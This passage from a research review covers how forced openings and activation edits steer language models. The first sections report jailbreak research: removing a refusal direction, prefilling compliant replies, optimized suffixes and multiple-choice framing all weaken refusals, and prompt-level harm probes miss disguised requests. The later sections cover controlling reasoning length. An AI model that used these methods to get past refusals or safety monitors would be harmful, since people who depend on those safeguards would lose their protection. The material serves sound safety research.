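The models then largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the vector instead caused refusals, and Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The success of removal varied with the model and its system instructions. On one benchmark, attacks using removal succeeded 78% of the time on the largest Qwen model. On Llama 2 70B, they succeeded 4.4% of the time with the model's default system instructions and 62.9% without them.

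Kwon did not find a similarly compact mechanism. Among the 70 requests with the milder opening, the best single direction separated refusals from answers with an AUROC of 0.73, while a probe that used all the activations reached about 0.85. Adding a direction computed from this contrast restored almost no refusals. Switching off any one of the model's 336 attention heads left refusals at 100%.

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, whereas Kwon used only harmful prompts with forced openings and compared refusal with compliance. Removing one direction can be enough to prevent refusal even if the model's choice in borderline cases depends on many directions. However, Kwon's evidence for this dependence on many directions is weak, and in SmolLM2 a single direction did as well as the full probe.

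Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, reached a similar middle position. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. With the safety direction removed, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in several categories unrelated to safety.

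What the single direction represents is also unclear. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025) distinguishes the two by token position, reading harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the template tokens after it. When the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally didn't.

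Kwon also initially reported that refusal depended on a feature separate from harm, but withdrew the claim. The apparent separation came largely from harmless requests that the model refused because they contained alarming words. In a better-controlled comparison, removing such words from harmful requests left refusals at 100%. A model can represent harm and refusal separately and still base its refusals mostly on harm, so this finding is compatible with the 2025 result.

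Removing a model's refusal direction and forcing its opening exploit different weaknesses. Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse while they randomly removed its refusal direction. The success rate of attacks that remove the direction then fell from 92.5% to zero, but prefilling still succeeded 83.7% of the time, barely less than before. Training instead on replies with harmful beginnings reduced prefilling's success rate to 3.0%, but removing the direction still worked in 77.7% of cases.

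### What a monitor on the prompt can catch

A forced opening does not change the activations over the prompt, so it does not affect a classifier that reads only the prompt. Kwon's probe flagged every harmful request in the attacked set and none of the ordinary harmless ones, which is its usual accuracy on these requests. Existing input filters are also unaffected, because they too read only the prompt. This is still useful to a company that runs the model itself, because a user who can write the start of the reply cannot evade the check by doing so.

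Accuracy on new material is a bigger problem. Kwon's probe gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests phrased like its training data, but only 0.49 to unsafe requests from another dataset. It also raised false alarms on 12% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Training on a wider mix of harmful requests raised the 0.49 to 0.89 but also raised the false alarm rate to 64%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested probes for detecting cyber misuse in the inputs to Google's models. It found them a useful complement to other classifiers, but reports that they still have difficulty when the type of input changes.

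The guarantee also disappears when an attacker changes the prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes at the last prompt token of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes caught about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside prompts designed to get past refusals. False alarm rates on harmless but alarming-sounding requests already ranged from 23% to 36%, and a lower threshold would have raised them further.

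Much of the missing signal was still present earlier in the prompt. Whenever Doda could locate the original request inside a missed prompt, the probe detected it there. Flagging a prompt if any of its tokens scored highly also flagged every harmless test prompt. A method that tracked how the activations changed across the user's message did much better, with a detection rate of 97% to 98% and a false alarm rate of 6% to 15%. Doda presents this method as a diagnostic tool and leaves testing it against attackers who adapt to it to future work.

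Arditi and colleagues found that, in a small Qwen model, adding a string of optimized text after a harmful request drew attention away from the request, and the refusal direction became about as weak as on harmless prompts. They studied only one such string in one model.

An ordinary change of format can also weaken the refusal signal inside a model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same hazardous questions. For questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open-ended form, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction fell from about 0.11 to 0.035 in the multiple-choice version, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. The instruction to answer with a letter reduced the likelihood of a refusal the most. Requesting a particular opening in the prompt can therefore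 weaken the signal that a monitor reads, which forcing the same opening can't do.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined three attacks that change the prompt. Before the model wrote anything, one attack suppressed the signal of refusal, another suppressed the signal of harm, and the third suppressed both. Once the model was writing harmful text, the signal of harm was strong for two of the attacks and moderate for the third. A monitor on the reply could therefore catch some requests that get past a monitor on the prompt.

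However, it would lose the immunity to forced openings, because the forced tokens are part of the reply. In Kwon's tests, the activations at the start of a normal reply to a harmful request scored 2.80 along the harm direction. A compliant opening lowered the score to 0.22, and an irrelevant cheerful one lowered it to −0.82. The result for the irrelevant opening suggests that the drop mostly reflects which words are there, rather than the refusal being suppressed, as Kwon had first thought.

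## How the first word of reasoning affects its length and result

When a reasoning model works on a mathematics problem, the first word in its thinking block strongly affects how much it writes before answering. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu et al., 2025) compared the 100 shortest and 100 longest responses that a 7-billion-parameter model gave to a set of competition problems. The shortest averaged about 260 tokens and tended to begin with "To" or "First", while the longest averaged more than 24,000 and tended to begin with "Okay" or "Alright".

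Lin and colleagues forced "To" as the first word to test whether the first word affects the length of reasoning, or whether the model just tends to write "Okay" when a problem looks hard. Averaged over tests in mathematics, science and programming, responses became 5.4 times shorter in the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.3 times shorter in a 32-billion-parameter one. The first word evidently does affect length, and "To" shortens reasoning without anyone forcing the model to stop. However, the models kept only 60% and 68% of their usual accuracy, respectively.

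### Changing one word and keeping the next 199

A word with as little content as "Okay" could have this effect in at least two ways. It might lead to a hesitant first sentence, which leads to a hesitant second one, so that the word itself soon stops mattering. Or the model might keep drawing on the word throughout its reasoning. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish between these possibilities.

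Liu and colleagues used three small models that DeepSeek had *distilled* from R1, meaning it had trained existing models to imitate the stronger model's outputs. Two are based on Qwen, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and one on Llama, with 8 billion. Most of the tests used 500 school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and 500 harder competition problems from MATH-500. "Okay", "Alright", "To" and "First" began at least 92% of the models' reasoning on GSM8K and nearly all of it on MATH-500. As in the earlier study, reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright" was longer on average, even when Liu and colleagues forced each word on every question. They capped reasoning at 8,192 tokens, so their averages understate the length of the longest cases.

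The main experiment took reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright", cut it off after 200 tokens, replaced only the first word, and had the model continue from there. If the first word affected length only through the text just after it, replacing it at this point would not change the length.

In one problem, a pet shop makes 50 cents on each goldfish, and after a week its owner is 45% short of the price of a $100 tank. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began its reasoning with "Okay, so I need to figure out", it wrote another 659 tokens after the first 200, finding the correct answer of 110 goldfish and then checking it several times. With "First" in place of "Okay", it reached 110 in another 224 tokens and stopped.

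The averages on GSM8K show the same pattern, including when the replacement goes the other way:

| Model | Change of first word | Remaining tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" | 1,461 → 419 | 88.6% → 86.3% |
| Qwen-7B | "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" | 1,019 → 483 | 94.8% → 93.7% |
| Llama-8B | "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" | 1,348 → 683 | 89.0% → 86.6% |
| Qwen-1.5B | "To" or "First" to "Okay" | 48 → 510 | 74.1% → 75.4% |
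| Qwen-7B | "To" or "First" to "Okay" | 43 → 75 | 82.8% → 83.0% |
| Llama-8B | "To" or "First" to "Okay" | 47 → 235 | 54.5% → 56.3% |

The model therefore continues to use the first word long after writing it, though the text that follows also affects the length. Qwen-1.5B's reasoning on GSM8K averages about 1,660 tokens after "Okay" or "Alright" and about 170 after "To" or "First". Changing the first word to "To" after 200 tokens, while keeping the text already written, gives a total of about 620. By this rough measure, the word accounts for about 70% of the difference and the preserved text for the rest.

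The edit can also produce odd phrases, such as "First, so I need to figure out", which might disturb the model. But accuracy on GSM8K fell by at most about three percentage points, and opposite replacements changed the length in opposite directions, which a general disturbance would not explain. The experiment only swapped words associated with long reasoning and words associated with short reasoning, in either direction. Replacing "Okay" with "Alright" would have measured any disturbance directly.

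The results for lengthening are less reliable on GSM8K. Reasoning that starts with "To" or "First" rarely reaches 200 tokens on this dataset, so only 165 of the 500 questions were usable for Qwen-1.5B, and the model had almost finished by the time the word changed. On MATH-500, where more reasoning remained, changing the first word to "Okay" raised Qwen-1.5B's remaining reasoning from 266 to 2,260 tokens and its accuracy from 62.8% to 70.9%. Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 53.4% to 66.8%. On easy problems, much of the extra text is redundant checking, but on harder problems some of it corrects mistakes.

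The effect extends beyond mathematics. Changing to "To" or "First" after 200 tokens shortened the remaining reasoning by 15% to 42% on a set of logic problems, but by only 5% to 13% on programming problems.

### The few positions that carry the effect

Liu and colleagues then looked for the places where the first word makes a difference. At each position, they gave the model the same text with "First" at the start and with "Okay" at the start, and compared the next-token distributions, p and q. They used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is built from two KL divergences:

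J = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½ (p + q).

Unlike KL divergence, J is the same whichever distribution comes first, and with natural logarithms it never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the model is about to write either "Wait" or "Therefore". J is about 0.15 if "Wait" has a probability of 60% after one opening and 10% after the other, but only about 0.005 if the probabilities are 60% and 50%.

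The most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for about 69% to 82% of the total divergence. Some concentration is expected, because most tokens in a calculation are nearly certain whatever the first word was. The sensitive positions were more common early in the reasoning but also occurred late. The model's attention to the first word tended to be higher at these positions, even after Liu and colleagues adjusted for how far into the text they were.

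To test whether this attention matters, they blocked the model's attention to the first word wherever J exceeded a threshold. Across the three models and both sets of mathematics problems, this reduced the gap in length between reasoning that began with "First" and reasoning that began with "Okay" by 51% to 96%. In one example, Qwen-7B solved a problem about two siblings' ages in 125 tokens after "First" and 1,030 after "Okay". With the attention blocked, it used 178 tokens after "First" and 168 after "Okay". All four answers were correct.

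Blocking attention at every third position affected more positions but closed less of the gap, so where attention is blocked matters. The same was true on logic problems, but on programming problems, blocking every third position worked better in two of the three models. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the first word has a weaker effect on programming problems and because their thresholds selected very few positions.

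In another test, the software kept the first word and the attention unchanged. Wherever J exceeded the threshold, it drew the next token from the distribution the model would have had after the other opening. Reasoning that began with "First" became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long when the software used the "Okay" distributions, even though it used them at fewer than 10% of positions. Using the "First" distributions in reasoning that began with "Okay" cut its length by 53% to 90%.

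This shows, as blocking could not, that different choices at a small share of positions are enough to redirect the whole text. The result is partly true by construction, because using the other distribution at every position would be equivalent to changing the first word, and the software replaced the distributions exactly where they differed most. The test also treats the selected positions as a group, so it can't show which of them lengthen the reasoning and which only change its wording.

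### Why these words matter

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, suggest that the training data links the first words "Okay" and "To" to different lengths of reasoning, though neither word refers to length. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on outputs from both R1, which often goes back over its steps, and V3, an ordinary chat model that works straight through a problem. Nothing in the data indicated why a given problem received one style or the other. A model trained on it may therefore have little basis for selecting a style, and its first word largely determines which one it uses.

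The evidence for this is indirect, because Nguyen and colleagues did not retrain the distilled models on different data. They trained other small models on mathematics solutions, half of them in prose and half in code. The models became increasingly certain about which style to use for each problem when each training problem came with only one style, but their choices stayed more balanced when each came with both.

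If the explanation is right, reasoning models with different training might show a weaker effect or show it with different first words. We can't tell from the three models that Liu and colleagues tested, since they all learned from R1. They are also far smaller than the leading reasoning models.

The distilled models often choose an unsuitable reasoning style. Nguyen and colleagues asked them to add numbers in base 7, where it is easy to slip into base 10. The models usually worked straight through, and forcing them to begin with "Okay" improved their performance by up to 60%. Asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, the Llama model answered 116 by default. After "Okay", it converted the numbers to base 10 as a check and gave the correct answer, 146.

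On questions about capital cities, the models reasoned at length by default and did better when forced to start with "To". The smallest model correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece when it started with "The", but when it started with "Okay", its reasoning led it to answer Thessaloniki. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to correct a mistake and to abandon a correct answer.

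### An early guess about the answer

In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that a model forms a rough guess as soon as it reads a question, before it starts reasoning. They suggest that if its reasoning then leads to a different answer, the model keeps checking its work, which makes the reasoning long. To find the guess, they forced the model to close its thinking block and answer immediately, 64 times for each question. They then measured how far these answers were from the one the model reached after reasoning.

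Reasoning was 21% to 43% longer on the half of the questions with the worse guesses, as measured by this distance. That range covers three models, including the full-sized DeepSeek-R1, and tasks from counting letters to competition mathematics.

Hard questions could produce both bad guesses and long reasoning. To test this, Dang and colleagues measured how much a model wrote before it first reached an answer. Within the same task, they found little difference between questions with good and bad guesses, and the extra length came after the first answer. Difficulty is therefore a less likely explanation, but it remains possible because a hard question may also need more checking.

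They also ran an experiment on a distilled model with 14 billion parameters, deleting the question as soon as the model had written an answer. This shortened the reasoning after that point by 31% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy. However, the model needs the question to check its answer, so deleting it could shorten the reasoning even if there were no guess.

In a better test, Dang and colleagues changed the guess itself by fine-tuning the model on statements that gave correct or incorrect answers to particular letter-counting questions. Incorrect statements lengthened its reasoning on those questions from 356 to 455 tokens, and correct ones shortened it from 601 to 412, compared with fine-tuning on statements about other questions. This is good evidence that the guess causally affects reasoning length, at least for one model on one simple task.

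The guess can't explain the results of changing the first word, because the question, and therefore the guess, stayed the same. The first word doesn't fully explain length either, since reasoning that starts with the same word still varies a great deal in length. A bad guess might also make a model more likely to begin with "Okay", in which case the two explanations would describe parts of the same process.

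### Whether a bad start leads to a wrong answer

The first word mainly sets a style of reasoning. A mistake in the early reasoning could damage the answer more directly. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the "first step", meaning everything a model writes before its first "Alternatively". These steps are much longer than the openings discussed so far, averaging 1,355 tokens in the benchmark they built from them.

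Two models, the distilled Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, made 64 attempts at each of 60 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. The researchers cut each attempt off after the first step, made the model answer immediately and recorded whether the answer was right. They then compared that answer with the one from the full attempt, using only the 37 or 38 problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others.

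For Qwen-7B, the accuracy of the full attempts dropped by 40% on average when the first step had led to a wrong answer. The correlation between the correctness of the early and final answers was 0.60. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern.

This doesn't show that the first step caused the later failure, because harder problems would produce more wrong first steps and more wrong final answers even if the first step had no effect on the answer. Liao and colleagues split the problems into three difficulty bands and still found drops of 43% in the hardest band and 33% in the easiest, but difficulty still varies widely within each band. A first step with no mistakes also counts as wrong if it is too incomplete for the model to answer from.

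The correlation between an attempt's opening and its result is enough to help choose which attempts to finish. Liao and colleagues generated the first 512 tokens of 64 attempts, had another model score them, and finished only the 16 with the highest scores. A majority vote among those 16 was about as accurate as one among all 64 and used less than 30% of the tokens.

To test for a causal effect, they took a model's own correct solution, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and placed the rest at the start of its thinking block, followed by "Alternatively". In another version, they also changed the final number by 1 or 10. For example, one altered solution still showed m = 100 and n = 13 but gave their sum as 103 instead of 113. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for Qwen-7B and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B.

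Difficulty can't explain this drop, because the problem and nearly all of the reasoning were the same. But the models may have been copying a stated answer rather than failing to recover from an early mistake. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct reasoning that ended with a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, including the same distilled Qwen-7B, repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. A model with 14 billion parameters did so in 30% of cases, and one with 32 billion in about 1%.

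*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a cleaner test. For each model, the researchers chose ten AIME problems that it sometimes solved and took one of its failed attempts at each. They made the model start from the first 15% of that attempt and continue 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the model started freely on the same problems. This is causal evidence that a bad start lowers accuracy, and it uses the model's own mistakes, but ten problems per model is a very small sample.

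Larger models may recover better from a flawed first step. Liao and colleagues built a benchmark of 53 problems, each with a flawed first step from which two distilled models had failed to recover. Most of the models they tested lost 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points of accuracy (two to six problems) when they had to continue from that step, but the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost none. These drops are much smaller than the drop from changing the final number, which also suggests that copying explains much of that result.

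von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that recovery is common. They inserted wrong steps, false facts, random characters and other disturbances into the reasoning of nine models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. In most cases, the models still reached the right answer on nearly all problems. Early disturbances did more harm than late ones, and recovering could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

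All nine models could already solve every problem in this test, whereas the ten-problem experiment used problems that each model sometimes got wrong. A bad start probably does the most harm when a problem is near the limit of what a model can do.

Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far. The paraphrase kept the content but removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check", and the continuation became shorter and less accurate. In their published example, the original begins "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" and the paraphrase begins "To solve this problem". Forcing "To" as the first word also shortened the reasoning and lowered accuracy, although the paraphrase changed much more than the first word.

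## Skipping, shortening and extending reasoning by force

Forcing "To" as the first word of a thinking block tends to shorten the reasoning without putting a limit on it. Blunter methods skip the reasoning, cut it off, prolong it or ban the words that usually prolong it.

| Method | What the software does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or dummy block | Writes a thinking block with nothing in it, or one stock sentence, and lets the model answer | Before the model's first token |
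| Forced end | Counts the thinking tokens and writes the end marker when they reach a budget | At the budget |
| Appended "Wait" | Blocks the end marker, writes "Wait" instead and lets the model go on | Each time the model tries to stop thinking |
| Suppressed reflection words | Gives "Wait", "Hmm" and similar words a very low logit | At every token |

Only the empty reasoning block controls the opening. The other methods also change the text that the model continues from, but they act later and can influence less of the output. By the time the software appends "Wait", the model has usually written a whole solution, and the word can only affect what the model does with it next. The software also has to monitor the output during generation, whereas forcing an opening takes one edit before generation starts.

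### An empty thinking block

Ma, He and colleagues (2025) introduced NoThinking in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. They prefilled a thinking block containing only "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and let the model write its solution. Their main model was DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model.

On AMC 2023, a set of school competition problems, NoThinking scored 51.3% with a limit of 700 tokens, compared with 28.9% for ordinary thinking. When a model reached the limit, the software closed the thinking block if it was still open and forced the words "Final Answer:". Ordinary thinking often needs thousands of tokens, so this mostly compares short, finished solutions with long, interrupted ones. The result is good evidence that an empty thinking block works better under a small token limit, but it gives little reason to believe that thinking is unnecessary.

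Without a limit, NoThinking used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens, but its single attempts were less likely to be right on every kind of task except theorem proving, where the two methods were about equal. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried an even simpler version on the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, forcing the end marker as the first token. Accuracy fell from 87.9% to 85.1% on GSM8K, from 90.2% to 80.6% on MATH-500, and from 53.5% to 24.2% on the 2024 AIME. On the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, the model did slightly better with the empty block than with thinking.

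### Why NoThinking gains from repeated attempts

NoThinking compares much better when the model may try each problem several times. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers generate n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

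Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the final score is the average over all problems. If 16 of 64 attempts at a problem are correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 69%.

How much a method gains from extra attempts depends on how its successes are spread across the problems. Suppose one method always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 50%. Another method solves each problem on 30% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 30%, but its pass@8 is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%.

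Ma and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. With around 3,500 tokens per attempt, thinking was more accurate on a single attempt, but NoThinking was more accurate with two or more. They tested whether NoThinking gives more varied answers and found no consistent difference. The amount of variety did tend to be more even from question to question with NoThinking, which they tentatively offer as a partial explanation.

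A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can pick out the correct attempt. In formal theorem proving, where a program checks each proof, Ma and colleagues got better results from parallel NoThinking attempts than from thinking, with a seventh of the delay and a quarter of the tokens. For problems without such a checker, they used the model's confidence to choose among the attempts, which also worked well on some tasks, including a set of olympiad mathematics problems.

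### Ending the reasoning at a budget

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used *budget forcing* to mean both forcing reasoning to end and appending "Wait" to extend it. They made their model, s1-32B, by fine-tuning an ordinary Qwen model for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models.

The software ends the reasoning by writing the end marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". This kept the model within its budget in every test run. Stating a token limit in the prompt worked in only 40% of runs, because the model couldn't count its tokens reliably. A limit on the number of steps worked in 60%, but the model wrote longer steps when it had to use fewer.

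Muennighoff and colleagues also tried generating answers repeatedly until the reasoning fit within a length limit. Accuracy fell as they loosened the limit, whereas it rose with a larger budget when they forced the reasoning to end. They suggest that reasoning stays short when the model takes the right approach from the start and grows long when it has to backtrack. If so, short reasoning is a sign of a good attempt, but cutting off a bad attempt would not correct its approach.

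Software can limit reasoning without always cutting it off abruptly. The software in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) raises the probability of the end marker when the model has used about 95% of its budget, and forces the marker only if the model is still reasoning at the limit.

A thinking budget can also change the answer when more than one is reasonable. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, studied how models interpret sentences such as "Some boys play". People usually infer that not all the boys play, although the sentence would be literally true if they all did. Qwen3-8B made this inference in 29.5% of cases with thinking off, in 66.7% when the software ended its thinking after 128 tokens, and in about 8% when the cutoff was 1,024 tokens. With no limit on its thinking, the model hardly ever made the inference.

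The model seems to favour the everyday reading early in its reasoning and the literal one later, so the reasoning budget partly determines which reading it gives. Most of the 40 open models that Kou and colleagues tested became more literal with full-length thinking, but the early rise was less common and did not appear in the larger Qwen3-32B. The wording of the forced end made little difference. At 1,024 tokens, Qwen's own stop phrase, which mentions limited time, gave almost the same result as the bare end marker.

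### Appending "Wait"

In an example from *s1*, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. The software blocks the end marker and adds "Wait". The model then rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

Repeating this raised s1-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%. The test has 30 problems, so the model solved 17 instead of 15. Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different words, blocking the end marker twice in each case:

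| What the software appended | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End marker not blocked | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Preventing the model from stopping did not help by itself, and it somewhat lowered scores on two of the tests. The text the software writes in place of the marker evidently matters, but the evidence for "Wait" over "Hmm" is a difference of one AIME problem. For another difference of the same size on those 30 problems, the researchers' 95% confidence interval ran from −13 to +20 percentage points.

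Accuracy levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a stricter procedure that keeps appending "Wait" until the reasoning reaches an exact length, but this doesn't guarantee that the added text is useful.

*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) trains the internal representation of a new token to use in place of "Wait". The new token improved accuracy more than "Wait" did in the cases where "Wait" helped, but brought no significant gain in the others. A better token can apparently make an extra round of reasoning more useful, but only where extra reasoning already helps.

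### Suppressing "Wait" and "Hmm"

A few months after *s1*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, with a method they named NoWait. They listed frequent words, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "verify", from 32 runs of the reasoning model QwQ-32B on competition problems. For each model, they found every token that contained one of these words, removed false matches such as "Ohio" for "oh", and suppressed the rest throughout the output.

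On three sets of mathematics problems, the method shortened the output of three large reasoning models by 13% to 31%. Changes in accuracy ranged from −2.7 to +6.0 percentage points, with no clear direction. The 51% reduction cited in the abstract comes from a vision model, Kimi-VL, whose accuracy fell on all four image tests. The largest reduction, 60%, came with a 7.25-point drop in accuracy.

The list also contains "but", "other", "now" and "any", which have many uses besides introducing second thoughts, so the experiment doesn't show that the savings come from banning reflection words alone. Models still check their work when the words are banned, just as they could still refuse when the usual words of refusal were suppressed. In one example with NoWait, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false solution and tested the remaining one in both original equations. Without NoWait, it derived essentially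 the same algebra five times.

Smaller models did worse. Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B lost more than 5 points on the 2024 AIME and more than 12 on the 2025 AIME. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training, since these models learned to reason by imitating larger ones, while Qwen3-32B was trained with reinforcement learning. That may be right, but the models trained by imitation are also the smaller ones, and Kou and colleagues point out that size and training method can't be separated within the Qwen3 family.

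Adding "Wait" can help, and banning it can be harmless, but the two experiments change different things. In *s1*, the software adds a check when a lightly trained model would have stopped, while NoWait removes some of the checks from models that make a great many. Both results make sense if each extra check helps less the more a model has already done, although no one has compared the two methods on the same models.

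### Why an empty block does not stop the reasoning

The markers fix where the thinking block ends, but the model can still work through the problem in its answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B still wrote an average of 7,980 tokens per AIME 2024 problem after a NoThinking prefill, compared with 14,142 normally. For Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had trained with empty thinking blocks, the prefill cut the average from 12,720 tokens to 2,511. Even 2,511 tokens is much more than the model needs to state an AIME answer, which is always a whole number below 1,000.

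Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, measured how common this is. They tested six models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.4, in up to six modes:

1. Thinking on.
2. Thinking off.
3. Thinking off, with an instruction to think step by step.
4. Thinking off, with an instruction that allows a very short lead-in but no explanation.
5. Thinking off, with an instruction to give the answer directly without any reasoning.
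6. Thinking off, with a prefilled reply that starts "The answer is" and opens a box for the answer.

The prefilled mode covered only the Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The questions were yes-or-no, multiple-choice, or open-ended mathematics problems. A judge model checked the text around the answer for at least one explicit reasoning step. On a sample of 600 responses, its verdicts matched those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average.

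| Type of question | Visible reasoning, thinking off | Visible reasoning, told to answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

On open-ended questions, turning thinking off barely affected whether the models wrote out their reasoning, and directly telling them not to reason failed more often than it worked. For example, Qwen3-32B was asked to find the area of a rectangle from its diagonal and to give the answer without any reasoning. It set up an equation for the width, solved it and multiplied the sides. When the question instead proposed an area of 50 and asked if that was correct, the model wrote only "yes".

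The type of question affects how often a model writes out its reasoning, and not only because open-ended questions tend to be harder. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and gave them to Qwen3-32B with thinking off. The model reasoned visibly in 87% of its responses to the multiple-choice version but only 37% for the yes-or-no version, with almost the same accuracy. For the open-ended version, it reasoned visibly in 90% of responses, and accuracy dropped from 78% to 53%. A model can check a given answer without writing much, but it usually needs intermediate steps to produce a number itself.

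An answer template leaves less room for disobedience than an instruction, and it costs more accuracy. These are averages for the four models that Lei and colleagues tested with the template:

| Type of question | Accuracy, thinking off | Told to answer directly | Answer template prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 77.7% | 72.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended | 83.8% | 71.6% | 32.8% |

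A model can ignore an instruction when it needs to calculate, and the models often did so on open-ended questions. With the template, the reply is already at the answer when the model writes its first token. Some models got around this by putting their working inside the answer box, or by giving an answer, explaining it and then giving a different one. The scoring counted only the first box, so the figures understate how often a reply eventually contained the right answer.

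The template was no more reliable at stopping the writing. On open-ended questions, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B were much more likely to give a bare answer with the template than with the instruction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to, and Qwen3-4B almost never did. A forced opening fixes what comes first, here the answer, but not how much the model writes after it.

All of these measurements cover only visible text. A model that writes only "yes" may still have reasoned partly in its internal activations, and some companies' models may reason in a hidden channel.

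### One sentence at the start of the thinking

A developer who leaves the thinking on can still influence its direction by writing its first sentence. Such a sentence changes two things at once, since it brings in an idea and it also adds tokens and displaces the model's usual first words. To separate the idea from the rest, Kou and colleagues used three sentences of exactly 26 tokens each. One was about what the speaker intends to convey, one called for careful step-by-step reasoning, and one was about checking what the words strictly entail. Their design allowed for a sentence at the start of the thinking block or just before its end. With the sentence at the start, the models drew the inference from "some" to "not all" at these rates:

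| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 29.5% | 65.4% | 39.7% |
| Ordinary thinking | 0.0% | 15.4% | 1.3% |
| Sentence on careful reasoning | 2.6% | 10.3% | 11.5% |
| Sentence on strict meaning | 9.0% | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Sentence on the speaker's intention | 12.8% | 29.5% | 44.9% |

The sentence about intention had the largest effect in all three models. The other two sentences were just as long, so length can't explain the difference. On a separate test of indirect answers, all three sentences lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 83.5%, to 78.2% with the sentence about intention and to 77.5% and 78.9% with the others. The loss therefore seems to come from forcing a sentence at all, not from the focus on intention.

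Kou and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. The experiments used only a few dozen items per word, and for Qwen3-8B the gap between 12.8% and 9.0% is smaller than the variation between runs. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, the sentence also fell short of the target the researchers had set in advance, which was to restore at least half of what thinking had removed.

### From tricks to settings and training

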